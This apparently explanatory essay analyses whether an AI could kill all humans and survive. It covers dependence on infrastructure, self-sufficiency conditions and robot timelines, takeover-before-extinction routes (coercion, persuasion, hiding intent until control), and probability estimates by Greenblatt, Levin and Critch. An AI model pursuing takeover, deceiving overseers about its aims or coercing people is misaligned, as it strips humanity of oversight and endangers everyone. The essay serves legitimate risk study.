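AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely effects of advanced AI, addresses that question in the blog post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who in 2022 compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts asks what would happen to the AI after that second, since both sides can lose a conflict.

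AI systems run in data centres that draw electricity from a grid. People operate the power plants, and they make and fit replacements for the many parts that break. Processors last about five to seven years, and new ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies carry out each step, and the steps are spread across the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI that killed these people would therefore lose the infrastructure it depends on, even if it left all the machines undamaged.

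A very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts accepts this, but argues that the AI could not be confident of it without testing its skills on real equipment. Until then, it would be risking its whole future on them. Better robots would reduce the risk but not remove it, because skill takes more than capable hardware, just as most people have hands capable of every manual trade but still take years to learn one.

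The AI could run the tests first, but AI Impacts replies that people would notice. Finding out whether an AI is lying about its goals may be very hard, but finding out whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid is much easier. This is a good point about an AI that has to practise in secret. It is much weaker if companies openly hand over the work to save money, since the AI would then practise as part of normal business without raising suspicion.

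The AI could also force or persuade the people with the right skills to keep working until it no longer needs them. AI Impacts thinks this would be significantly harder than winning over a small group, because the AI would need all the relevant people, who live in many countries and hold different views.

One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant must already be competent enough to have secured its independence, and would hardly overlook something so obvious. Another expected that an AI bent on expansion would keep a number of people alive, possibly for generations, because that would be the easiest way to become self-sufficient. A reader on AI Impacts' site complained that the post was written without any effort to consider the problem from the AI's side, and so overstated the difficulties.

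The first of these criticisms assumes that an agent would gain the ability to kill and the ability to maintain an industrial economy together. It might, if both come from a very high general intelligence. But Sotala argued that crucial capabilities can also come separately, and killing people doesn't require knowing how to make a processor. The AI Impacts argument shows that an agent would need more capability to kill everyone and then continue to exist than it would need just to kill everyone.

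### Dependence as a protection

In a 2023 article in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued from the same dependence that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. They wrote that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment. AI at the time did none of these, and it relied on people for energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A superintelligence, they reasoned, would presumably recognise this reliance and try to preserve humanity, which it would need as much as we need oxygen-producing plants. They therefore expected mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides.

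They allowed that the position would change if machines took over everything from mining and shipping to chip factories and cable-laying. A superintelligent AI might then decide that people were no longer needed. But fully automating the economy would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step.

The comparison with plants is only partly reassuring, because an AI that depends on people has a reason to preserve the ones it needs for only as long as it needs them. Ajeya Cotra, whose computing estimates Karnofsky used, guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. That is about one percent of humanity or less, though the true number is higher if her guess leaves out the people who feed and care for the workers. Dependence therefore gives a self-interested AI a strong reason not to cause extinction, but a much weaker reason not to cause a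 catastrophe that kills most people.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that the checkpoints would hold. They argue that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion, and would probably find ways to acquire resources without human help. They find the earlier checkpoint, before anyone builds such a system, more promising. But it works only if people can recognise that a system is dangerous and agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

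Their reply is convincing about persuasion but less so about production, because a superintelligent planner with no robots would still have to get them from somewhere. The more serious problem with checkpoints is that people may pass them willingly. Automating a mine or a factory looks like an ordinary investment at the time, and the company has no reason to think the decision affects human survival.

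Richards and colleagues also wrote that robotics was advancing far more slowly than AI and would probably continue to, because AI progresses in a digital world where copying is nearly instantaneous. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee describe some of what has happened since. Manufacturers now produce humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands. Waymo has working driverless taxis and now mainly needs to build and license more of them. Developers have begun training robots by imitation and by trial and error, methods they also use to train language models.

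Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their software is poor. If that is right, advances in AI will improve robots too, and the gap that Richards and colleagues relied on should narrow. Their main factual claim, that AI systems can't maintain themselves without people, still holds.

### A condition for self-sufficiency

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, such a population would have to repair and eventually replace everything it ran on. To grow, it would also have to mine materials, manufacture chips, and build data centres and power sources. Over longer periods, it would have to find substitutes for whatever ran short and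 adapt to heat and pollution from its own industry.

Growth is more than an agent needs in order to survive. The minimum is that, for every essential input, production without people must start before the existing stock fails. Let S be the time that the stock of an input would last with nobody to look after it, and R the time that machines would take to start producing it by themselves. The condition is

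R < S for every essential input.

The words "every essential input" make this demanding. In the example below, the chip lifespan comes from the AI Impacts range, and the other numbers are invented.

| Input | Existing stock lasts | Production restarts after | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 6 years | 4 years | In time |
| Robots | 2 years | 1 year | In time |
| Grid parts | 6 months | 18 months | One year too late |

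The AI in this example stops after six months, when its chips could have lasted another five and a half years. Even chips that lasted a century wouldn't keep it running longer. Chip production, which would take four years to restart, can't resume because the factories use the same grid. An assessor who looked only at chips, the best-known part of the supply chain, would wrongly conclude that the AI would keep running.

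Restarting production is also not enough if the new supply is too small. In the long run, the number of machines that an economy can keep in use is

yearly production × average life.

If machines working alone could make chips at one percent of today's rate, and each chip lasted six years, they could sustain a stock equal to six percent of what is now produced in a year. That might be plenty for a small population of AI systems but far too little to run as many as existed before.

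Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, names several stages in AI's replacement of human workers. In every major sector of the economy, removing all the people has always reduced output to zero. A combine harvester harvests nothing if nobody drives or repairs it. AI reaches adequacy in a sector when machines can first produce some output without people, however little. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would speed the sector up. Self-sufficiency therefore requires adequacy in AI production, but it also requires enough output to keep up with wear.

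The number of inputs matters too. Suppose there are 50 essential inputs and the AI has a 95 percent chance of meeting the condition for each. If these chances are independent, it meets all 50 with probability

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 percent. This is the reverse of the calculation about isolated communities. Humanity survives if any one community does, so having many of them helps. The AI survives only if none of its essential supplies fails, so having many of them hurts.

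But independence is as doubtful here as it was earlier. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many physical tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned together to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions. A single advance of that kind could bring most of the inputs within reach at once, in which case the 8 percent estimate would be much too low.

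Cotra points out that an AI system might be capable of running every power plant in the world while people still ran them. If everyone then died, it might not be able to build and deploy robots quickly enough to save the grid. Cotra doubts that this gap between ability and use would last more than a couple of years within the AI industry, because its companies are keen to automate and face few regulations. She also expects an ambiguous period in which a few people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure whether machines could keep it running without them, since the only conclusive test would be to remove those people.

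### One AI, two robots and a world of spare parts

All of this assumes that an AI would try to keep something like the present economy going, but it might start again with much less. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), an essay on how suddenly a superintelligence might appear, one participant argued that the power supply would fail within weeks or months of humanity's death and that the AI would then fail too, and the reply was a thought experiment.

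In one hypothetical case, everyone on Earth has died and one AI remains. It is as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and runs on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. Each time the robots salvage another chip and solar cell, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from scrap. Because the AI doesn't need the grid, the grid's failure wouldn't stop it, and it is unclear what else would within weeks.

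The participant who had raised the objection accepted that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully. The thought experiment makes S in the condition above much longer, because a few robots with the leftovers of a civilization of eight billion people would have an enormous stock relative to their needs. This resembles the grace period that Rodriguez describes for human survivors.

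Others in the discussion were less convinced, because the robots and panels might wear out long before the AI could manufacture new chips. Each robot built from scrap would probably be less reliable and less dexterous than the one that built it, and building it would wear out the builder. With only one or two robots, a single accident could end the project. An AI that relied on them would take a much larger risk than one that waited until it was self-sufficient, though people might discover its plans while it waited.

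Whether the process takes off depends on how many working successors each robot builds before it breaks down. If the number stays above one, the population grows, and if it stays below one, the population dies out. Suppose that each of the first two robots builds two successors. With no loss of quality, there are 256 robots in the seventh generation after the originals. Now suppose that each generation can build only 90 percent as many successors as the one before:

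2, 1.8, 1.62, 1.46, 1.31, 1.18, 1.06, 0.96, ...

With this modest loss of quality, the population peaks at about 28 robots in the seventh generation, then shrinks until none remain. An AI as clever as von Neumann might also learn from its mistakes and make each generation better than the last, and nobody has evidence to show which effect would be larger.

Chips are the other weak point. Solar panels can last for decades, so chips would probably run out first. How soon depends on how much computing it takes to control a robot. The participants noted that some people assume each robot would always need thousands of processors, in which case the salvaged chips might run out before the AI could make more. But today's supply chains are complicated partly because companies designed them for cheap mass production. Simpler, slower methods might exist that no company would choose, so the complexity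 of today's supply chains doesn't show how complex a replacement would have to be.

The thought experiment also assumes that the leftover equipment is intact and that nobody else wants it. A catastrophe that killed everyone by wrecking the environment could also ruin much of the equipment the AI would need. While any people were still alive, they would be using the same panels, batteries and tools. The thought experiment therefore lowers the threshold for an AI to survive after human extinction, but it doesn't explain how an AI with two robots could have caused that extinction.

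### When might AI no longer need people?

In the Asterisk debate, Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

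Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier he had written about small robots that delivered lunches on a university campus, which worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. Waymo's software handled 99 percent of situations a decade ago, but the last fraction of a percent took an unpredictable number of years. Once a humanoid robot has all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

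He also thinks present robots are a long way from that prototype. Robots can dance fairly easily, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it because they lack the human hand's many touch sensors and very fine control. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, whereas a prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

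Cotra asks whether it would be reasonable to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is growing, but not that repairability improves predictably. The table shows how much depends on the number of robots needed, assuming that 10,000 are built in the first year, production doubles every year, and none wear out.

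| Robots needed | Years until that many exist |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | 7 |
| 10 million | 10 |
| 100 million | 14 |
| 1 billion | 17 |

Cotra speaks of "millions of bodies" for an AI civilization of reasonable size, a number that fits within her ten years. Lee's 100 million or more does not fit, even on the generous assumption that production doubles every year. If every robot needed replacing after a week, it would take 14 years instead of 7 to have the first million working robots. Nobody has shown that production will double every year for so long, and the calculation doesn't cover whether the robots could do the work.

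Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee imagines that everybody in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know settings for particular machines that they have never written down. An AI that took that long would not meet the condition for self-sufficiency, because its chips would fail first. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. Alternatively, she says, the AI may be good enough at learning from books and experiments to do the job badly at first and then improve.

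Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that a shortage of trained workers already limits the building of chip factories outside Taiwan. Lee wasn't sure that this would lead to automation, since the routine tasks are probably automated already and the shortage may be of expertise. That objection is somewhat persuasive for chips, and more so for the many more ordinary inputs further up the supply chain, where replacing the last few people is less profitable.

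They were closer to agreeing on weaker milestones. Cotra described a thousand people sustaining an AI population by doing unskilled work, wearing cameras on their heads and taking directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency if people were willing, though he hoped they would not be. But he thought it would take far more than a thousand people, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is spread across so many places. Robots might do 99 percent of the work in a mine in Chile, but somebody would still have to be there to do the rest. Logging, laying cables through crawl spaces and many other jobs would also need people on site.

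The number of people that AI still needs may be more useful to an assessor than the date on which it needs none. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain, count the people in it and track that number over time. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers depends on a society's cooperation, but one that needs a few thousand might be able to rely on threats or willing helpers. Outsiders could also measure this number without knowing anything about an AI's goals.

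Lee and Cotra disagree about which signs to look for. Lee watches humanoid robots in particular, because he expects specialised machines to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and leave people with the remainder. Cotra would treat any growing share of automation in the supply chain as evidence for her view. She also thinks AI might skip conventional robots by inventing a radically different technology, and that nobody can say this is very unlikely. Lee thinks such a technology might take decades to develop.

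### Agents that do not need to survive

An agent needs to be self-sufficient only if it has a reason to keep existing after the population is dead, and most goals give it one. Swoboda and colleagues explain the usual reasoning, which is that an AI that has ceased to exist can't accomplish its objectives, so survival is useful for almost any final goal. An AI with long-term aims therefore has to be able to replace human labour before the last workers die. It would need to run a whole industrial economy, which raises the capability threshold a lot.

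Shulman's model of when an AI would attack shows how strongly this could deter it. Take the earlier example, in which success was worth 100, failure 0 and cooperation 60, giving a threshold of 60 percent. Let q be the chance that the AI can keep itself going after everyone is dead, and suppose that the outcome is worth nothing to it if it can't. Success is then worth 100q on average, and the AI attacks only if

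P > 0.6 / q.

If q is 90 percent, the AI needs at least a 67 percent chance of killing everyone for the attack to be worthwhile, and if q is 75 percent, it needs at least 80 percent. If q is below 60 percent, the attack would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to kill everyone. As AI becomes more self-sufficient, q rises and this protection weakens, even if the AI's goals stay the same.

An agent whose aim is the killing itself doesn't care about q. AI Impacts compares this to murder-suicide, which occurs among humans. It worries less about such an agent than about one that kills to gain power, because an AI without long-term goals also has less reason to seize resources or remove people who might interfere. That makes an attack less likely, but an agent of this kind that did want everyone dead would face a lower threshold. Human attackers who seek extinction are always in this position,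 since they can't outlive their own species.

Infrastructure still limits an agent that is willing to die, unless the harm continues by itself. The agent doesn't need to last indefinitely, but its supplies must outlast the people it is trying to kill. Isolated communities might hold out for decades, while a power grid without people to run it might fail within months and stop any AI that depended on it.

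An AI could also want to survive but be wrong about whether it can, and its dependence on people would deter it only if it understood that dependence. One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* described an outcome more like a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war. A system of limited ability seizes computers, communications and power without thinking through the consequences, and does terrible damage. Later it needs maintenance, but gets no reply when it tries to contact the people who used to do it. The reader was looking for the most harm the weakest system could do, and suspected that systems able to cause great harm but unable to foresee the harm to themselves might arrive sooner than more competent ones.

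## Whether taking control first lowers the capability needed

An agent that wanted everyone dead could take control of the world first and cause extinction later, at whatever pace it chose. By then it would command the world's factories, police forces and workers, and people would have lost most of their means of stopping it.

To see when this lowers the threshold, suppose for simplicity that capability is a single quantity. Let K be the capability needed to kill everyone while people can still resist, C the capability needed to take control, and L the capability needed to kill everyone once in control. The agent can choose the easier route, so the threshold for extinction is

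min(K, max(C, L)).

Taking control first lowers the capability needed only if taking control and causing extinction afterwards each require less capability than causing extinction without control. Causing extinction afterwards probably does require less, because resistance would be weaker and the agent would have more resources. But it would still require some capability, because survivors would still be scattered, which is what makes the last steps towards extinction so hard.

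Taking control first also makes self-sufficiency easier to achieve. An agent that kills everyone at once and wants to go on existing must already have machines that can maintain themselves, whereas an agent in control could have people build those machines and delay the killing until the machines worked.

### Rotterdam in 1940

The Existential Risk Observatory made this argument against the RAND study, which had asked only about killing everyone. Those who seize power seldom kill all the people in the territory they want, the Observatory wrote. They show enough strength, and destroy enough of their opponents' ability to resist, that the rest give in. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender:

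1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%.

The Observatory rounds this to 0.01 percent. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people, a tenth of the minimum death toll in Sotala's definition of a catastrophe.

Anne Frank House's *Germany bombs Rotterdam the Netherlands surrenders* puts the death toll from the bombing of Rotterdam at around 850, with close to 80,000 people left homeless. The whole invasion killed about 2,300 Dutch soldiers and more than 3,000 civilians, only 0.06 percent of the country's population, so the exact toll in Rotterdam hardly matters.

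A conquest's death toll measures how much killing it took, but estimating the capability needed requires knowing what capabilities the conqueror had. Germany had invaded with an army of about 150,000. By the day Germany bombed Rotterdam, this army had been advancing for four days, its tanks had cut the Dutch off from their allies, and the Dutch commander, General Winkelman, had told his government that the situation was critical. Germany then threatened to bomb Utrecht as well. An attacker able to kill 1,150 people but without an army would not have obtained the surrender.

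The Dutch government had also authorized Winkelman to surrender, and nearly all his troops obeyed when he ordered them to lay down their arms. The surrender was still incomplete, since troops in Zeeland fought on for three days, many warships escaped to Britain, and the government continued the war from London with its colonies. Nobody could order the whole world to surrender, so an agent seeking control of it would need many surrenders, and each country could see how the agent had treated the ones before it.

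People surrender when they expect to live. When Winkelman surrendered the Netherlands in 1940, he told his soldiers that he wanted to spare civilians. People who knew that extinction would follow would not have that reason to stop fighting, so the agent would have to hide its intention or form it after taking control. In the same war, the Soviet Union lost about 27 million people, roughly one in seven, and did not surrender. That share is about a thousand times larger than the one in the Rotterdam example, so 0.01 percent can't serve as a general estimate of how much of a population an agent would have to kill to take control.

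The occupation that followed the surrender supports the Observatory better. The Germans killed about 70 percent of the Jews in the Netherlands, helped by the country's well-organised population registers. They could not have done this before they controlled the country. But they relied on Dutch police and officials, and they lost control after five years because other states defeated Germany. An agent that controlled the whole world would have no such enemies outside its territory. The Observatory points out that such an agent could spend billions of years on the killing if necessary, although it would also have to keep control for that long.

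An AI might not need force to take control. The Observatory suggests that it could shape what people believe until they no longer wanted to resist, or pay people to do what it needed. If so, C could be well below what a military conquest requires. The Rotterdam example is not evidence for this. It is also much harder to estimate what persuasion can achieve than how large an army must be.

### Does the argument change the question?

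One reader complained that the Observatory had changed the question. The RAND team had asked whether AI could cause extinction, and the Observatory had replied that AI could take control. The reader added that losing control to AI would not make nuclear weapons any more capable of killing everyone.

Sienicki and Sienicki give grounds for taking this complaint seriously, because they set out a separate chain of steps for permanent disempowerment, none of which requires anyone to die. Even strong evidence for the entire chain would therefore not be evidence that extinction follows.

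But a takeover can still be a route to extinction, and an estimate that left it out would be too low. The two claims fit together as

P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover).

As an invented example, if the chance of a takeover were 20 percent and the chance of extinction after one were 25 percent, the chance of extinction by this route would be 5 percent. The Observatory's argument supports a higher estimate of the chance of a takeover, but it provides little evidence about the chance of extinction afterward, except that an AI in control could cause extinction if it wanted to.

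Taking control first makes extinction easier to achieve, though harder to estimate. The RAND team and the Observatory both wanted to study capabilities and leave motives aside, but once an AI holds effectively all power, what happens to people depends mostly on its goals.

### Why extinction might follow

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives two reasons why he expects an AI that is completely indifferent to people to kill everyone.

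One reason an AI might cause human extinction is to get resources. Living things contain energy, and the AI would gain by collecting it as long as that took less energy than it yielded. The much larger supply of energy elsewhere in the solar system wouldn't protect anyone, since the AI could take both. If the AI captured the sun's output, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it.

The other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be dangerous even if the people themselves were not. Soares thinks it would be easier to remove them than to watch them forever. Someone who replied to him disagreed, arguing that an advanced AI society could keep several AI guards for every living human, using few resources compared with feeding that human. This seems right for an AI with a large economy of its own, but one that had only just taken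 power might not have the resources for the guards.

Soares also answers the objection that people have not wiped out horses. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of the remaining horses are alive because people enjoy having them around. By analogy, people would survive if the AI enjoyed having them around, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to make an AI that does.

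The argument from **industrial expansion**, the very fast growth of automated industry, is a more general version of the argument from resources. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* on AISafety.info uses it to answer people who think remote communities would outlast any attack. The AI might well ignore such communities because they would pose no threat, but they would still be exposed to the side effects of its industry, which could grow until it had changed the whole planet.

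Waste heat shows how quickly this could happen. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 6,000 times as much. If industry started at its present size and doubled its energy use every year, then after six years its heat would equal about 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight. After 13 years it would exceed all of it, because

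2^13 = 8,192.

Nobody knows whether industry could double every year for so long, and an AI might move much of it into space. But if industry stayed on Earth, it would take only about seven doublings to go from modestly affecting the climate to making the planet unlivable.

Industrial expansion matters to an assessor because it could threaten every community through a common cause. Distance protects a community from an attack on a city, or from an epidemic, but not from a change to the whole planet. The agent would not have to find the last survivors, which may be the hardest part of a direct attack, or want them dead. This is the best reason to think that L is much lower than K. Building the industry would take enormous capability, but the agent could acquire it after taking control.

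### What it would cost to keep people alive

In a reply to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by letting everyone die. A trillionth of what the world economy produces in a year is about $100. He wrote that humanity would gladly spend more than that on many things it hardly cares about, such as respecting gods few people believe in.

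The figure is so small because keeping people alive would mainly just delay the AI. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that protecting people would probably slow an industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that expected to use the resources of many galaxies for billions of years would lose almost nothing by starting a month late.

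Keeping people alive would take so few of an AI's resources that even a weak reason to do it might be enough. An AI might pick up a slight wish to keep people alive during training, or it might expect something in return. Greenblatt mentions trade with aliens the AI might meet later, who might care what had happened to humanity, and acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate each do what the other would want because they predict that the other will do the same. These ideas are very speculative.

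People could survive but live in grim conditions. Protecting the Earth's environment takes more resources than protecting people alone, so an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might destroy the biosphere and house them in shelters, leaving humanity permanently disempowered but not extinct.

Greenblatt describes three ways in which a slight wish could fail to save people:

- The AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay cost it far more than a millionth of what it valued.
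- Several AI systems might be racing each other to expand. An AI that paused to protect people would then lose a large part of its share to its rivals.
- The AI might simply never get around to it. People and organisations rarely attend to tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of what they do, even when these would cost almost nothing.

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A delay of a few days can greatly affect which AI systems obtain resources, even though it barely changes the total they can obtain.

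One reader objected in the replies to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that caring slightly about people doesn't mean setting aside a small share of resources for them. Somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 percent of it on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might still be an entire galaxy, and an AI might prefer every other use it has for a galaxy to preserving the Earth.

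Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a tiny share of whatever it has. Most people, rich or poor, wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. His reply clarifies the claim but also makes it more demanding, because the AI has to respect the people who already exist. A mild preference for a universe with humans in it would not be enough. Soares adds that an AI that cared a little about something like humans might replace them with an improved copy, which he would count as killing them.

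An AI would not have to kill people for lack of resources, because keeping them alive would take so few. Whether it would choose to keep them alive depends on how AI systems acquire their values, and neither side has much evidence about that.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt uses these considerations to make numerical estimates, all of which assume that misaligned AI systems (systems that go badly against their developers' intentions) have already taken over. He counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years, so his estimate covers both fast and slow extinction. He also counts people as dead if an AI alters their minds so drastically, without their consent, that they become someone else.

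His figure for industrial expansion starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motivation isn't enough. The chance that the motivation exists and is enough is then

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly 70 percent. He raises this slightly, because the AI might care a good deal more than a little (he gives that about 30 percent) or might not want a fast expansion. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. Within that 25 percent, he attributes 15 percentage points to literal extinction.

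An AI might also actively want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans are prominent in the data AI systems learn from, so a system could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on ones less specific than the condition of the people now alive. Finally, the takeover itself could kill everyone.

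| Cause, given a takeover | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| Active wish to kill people or do something equivalent | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Total | About 25% |

The three figures add up to 24 percent. If the causes were independent, the chance that at least one of them led to extinction would be

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22.

Greenblatt rounds to 25 percent, which is reasonable for numbers as rough as these.

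In the other 75 percent of cases somebody survives, but he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity that dies is therefore

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half. For today's population, that is more than 4 billion people. About half of these expected deaths come from cases in which humanity survives, so a reader who knew only the total could not work out the chance of extinction.

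Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and his estimates have changed. In an earlier reply to Soares, he gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these imply a 33 percent chance of extinction after a takeover. He later cut the chance of more than 99 percent dying to about 20 percent, so the chance of extinction could be at most about 20 percent. His 2025 estimate of 25 percent is between these earlier and later figures for extinction.

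The estimate is most sensitive to the 85 percent chance that the AI cares at least a little. One reader followed the same reasoning but could not put that chance above 10 to 15 percent. If it is 12 percent and the next step is unchanged, the chance that a small motivation saves people falls from about 70 percent to about 10 percent. Industrial expansion would then kill most people in nearly every takeover. Nearly all of the disagreement between Greenblatt and this reader is about the AI's values, since they agree on what an AI in control could do and how much it would give up by keeping people alive.

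### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

Greenblatt expects that, among AI systems that manage to take over, the less powerful ones may kill a larger share of people. A very powerful AI could make its success almost certain without killing many people, but a weaker one might be unable to, and might still see the survivors as a danger after taking power. Christiano similarly argues that a weak AI may have to carry out some threats before people back down.

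Failed attempts could also kill many people. If there are many rogue AI systems in different situations, it becomes more likely that at least one would gain from mass deaths, even if most would not.

Some readers thought this understated the danger. One argued that killing everyone to make a takeover easier is by far the most plausible path to extinction. This reader reasoned that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about sabotage, missiles or a rival AI, and that its later plans would be much simpler without people. Greenblatt had compared takeovers with coups, which often involve surprisingly little bloodshed, but the reader objected that coup leaders need people to rule and an AI would not.

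Greenblatt argues that killing large numbers of people provokes a response, which an AI that is slowly gaining power has good reason to avoid. Such an AI may also want human allies for a while. He adds that if an AI's position were secure after 30 percent of people had died, it might gain little by raising the figure to 90 percent. It would gain even less by pursuing the last isolated communities, which can't launch missiles or build a rival AI.

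A weak AI probably also still depends on human workers, which gives it a strong reason not to kill everyone (see the previous section).

An AI that has only just become able to take control has the most to gain by killing people but may be unable to kill everyone, while a far more capable AI could kill everyone but would have little need to. An assessor therefore can't assume that the risk of extinction rises steadily with capability, which complicates the idea of a single threshold.

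### Few deaths or extinction

John Clark Levin doubts that a hostile superintelligence would kill about half of humanity. He thinks either relatively few deaths or extinction is more likely.

Levin thinks people would fight back if industry were destroying the planet around them. Either they would win before the AI gained a decisive advantage, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Billions would die as a side effect while others survived only if the AI cared enough about people to choose a less deadly way of taking power, but too little to mind killing billions of them afterwards. Levin considers this a narrow range of concern for people.

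He also argues that societies protect people well until their defences fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. Hospitals keep mortality low in an epidemic until they are full, and an army can shield civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle would kill only half the passengers.

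Finally, he doubts that a rogue AI would be as calculating as Greenblatt supposes. He writes that when today's systems defy people, they have often lapsed into confused or malicious behaviour. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, so people would not be safe just because keeping them alive takes few resources.

Levin's case for few middling outcomes is fairly persuasive, but his case for extinction is weaker. Unlike an airliner, which is one small object that hits the ground once, humanity is spread over every continent. The historical cases in earlier sections show that when a society's defences fail, most of its people may die while many still survive. Levin's argument about resistance also applies best before the takeover is complete. Greenblatt describes AI systems that already hold effectively all power, and they might have no need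 to exterminate people whose resistance could achieve nothing.

Levin's own estimate has three parts:

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills fewer than 1% | 63% |

Greenblatt's 25 percent assumes that a takeover has happened, but Levin's 29 percent does not, so the closeness of the two figures doesn't show that they nearly agree. Levin's 63 percent includes futures in which no AI takes over, perhaps because people made AI safe or constrained it.

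Levin says that, given a takeover, he expects about 89 percent of people to die. He doesn't show the calculation, but the same number results from assuming that takeovers account for exactly the 37 percent of cases in which more than 1 percent of people die, and that half of humanity dies in the middle category:

(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.89.

On the same assumption, Levin's chance of extinction or near-extinction after a takeover is 29 ÷ 37, or about 78 percent, which is about three times Greenblatt's 25 percent. The comparison is imperfect because Levin groups extinction with outcomes where a remnant survives in zoo-like conditions. His chance of strict extinction is therefore lower than 78 percent, but he doesn't say by how much.

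### Extinction without a seizure of power

Andrew Critch, one of the authors of the taxonomy of catastrophes described earlier, thinks extinction is most likely to come without any AI seizing control. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gives a 35 percent chance that humanity loses control of one of the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs), roughly AI systems able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and dies out as a result. He adds a further 50 percent for a slower process, in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI. The two don't overlap, so his total is 85 percent. Among the 65 percent of futures that avoid the early disaster, the slower process causes extinction in

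50 ÷ 65 ≈ 77%.

Critch calls the slower process industrial dehumanization. He expects most of the danger from it to arise between 2030 and 2040, and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. He divides the economy in two. The machine economy contains what machines need, such as mining, construction, manufacturing, utilities and freight. The human economy contains what only people need, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. As companies automate the machine economy, it could become able to run and grow without people. The human economy would shrink, and pollution, resource exhaustion or armed conflict would eventually kill everyone.

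This could happen even if the AI systems obeyed their owners perfectly, as long as enough owners didn't mind the result. Critch expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate the process and to gain power from it until they die too. Some would be shortsighted or care only about their own group, some would dislike humanity, and others would see AI as humanity's rightful successor. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he believes more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals.

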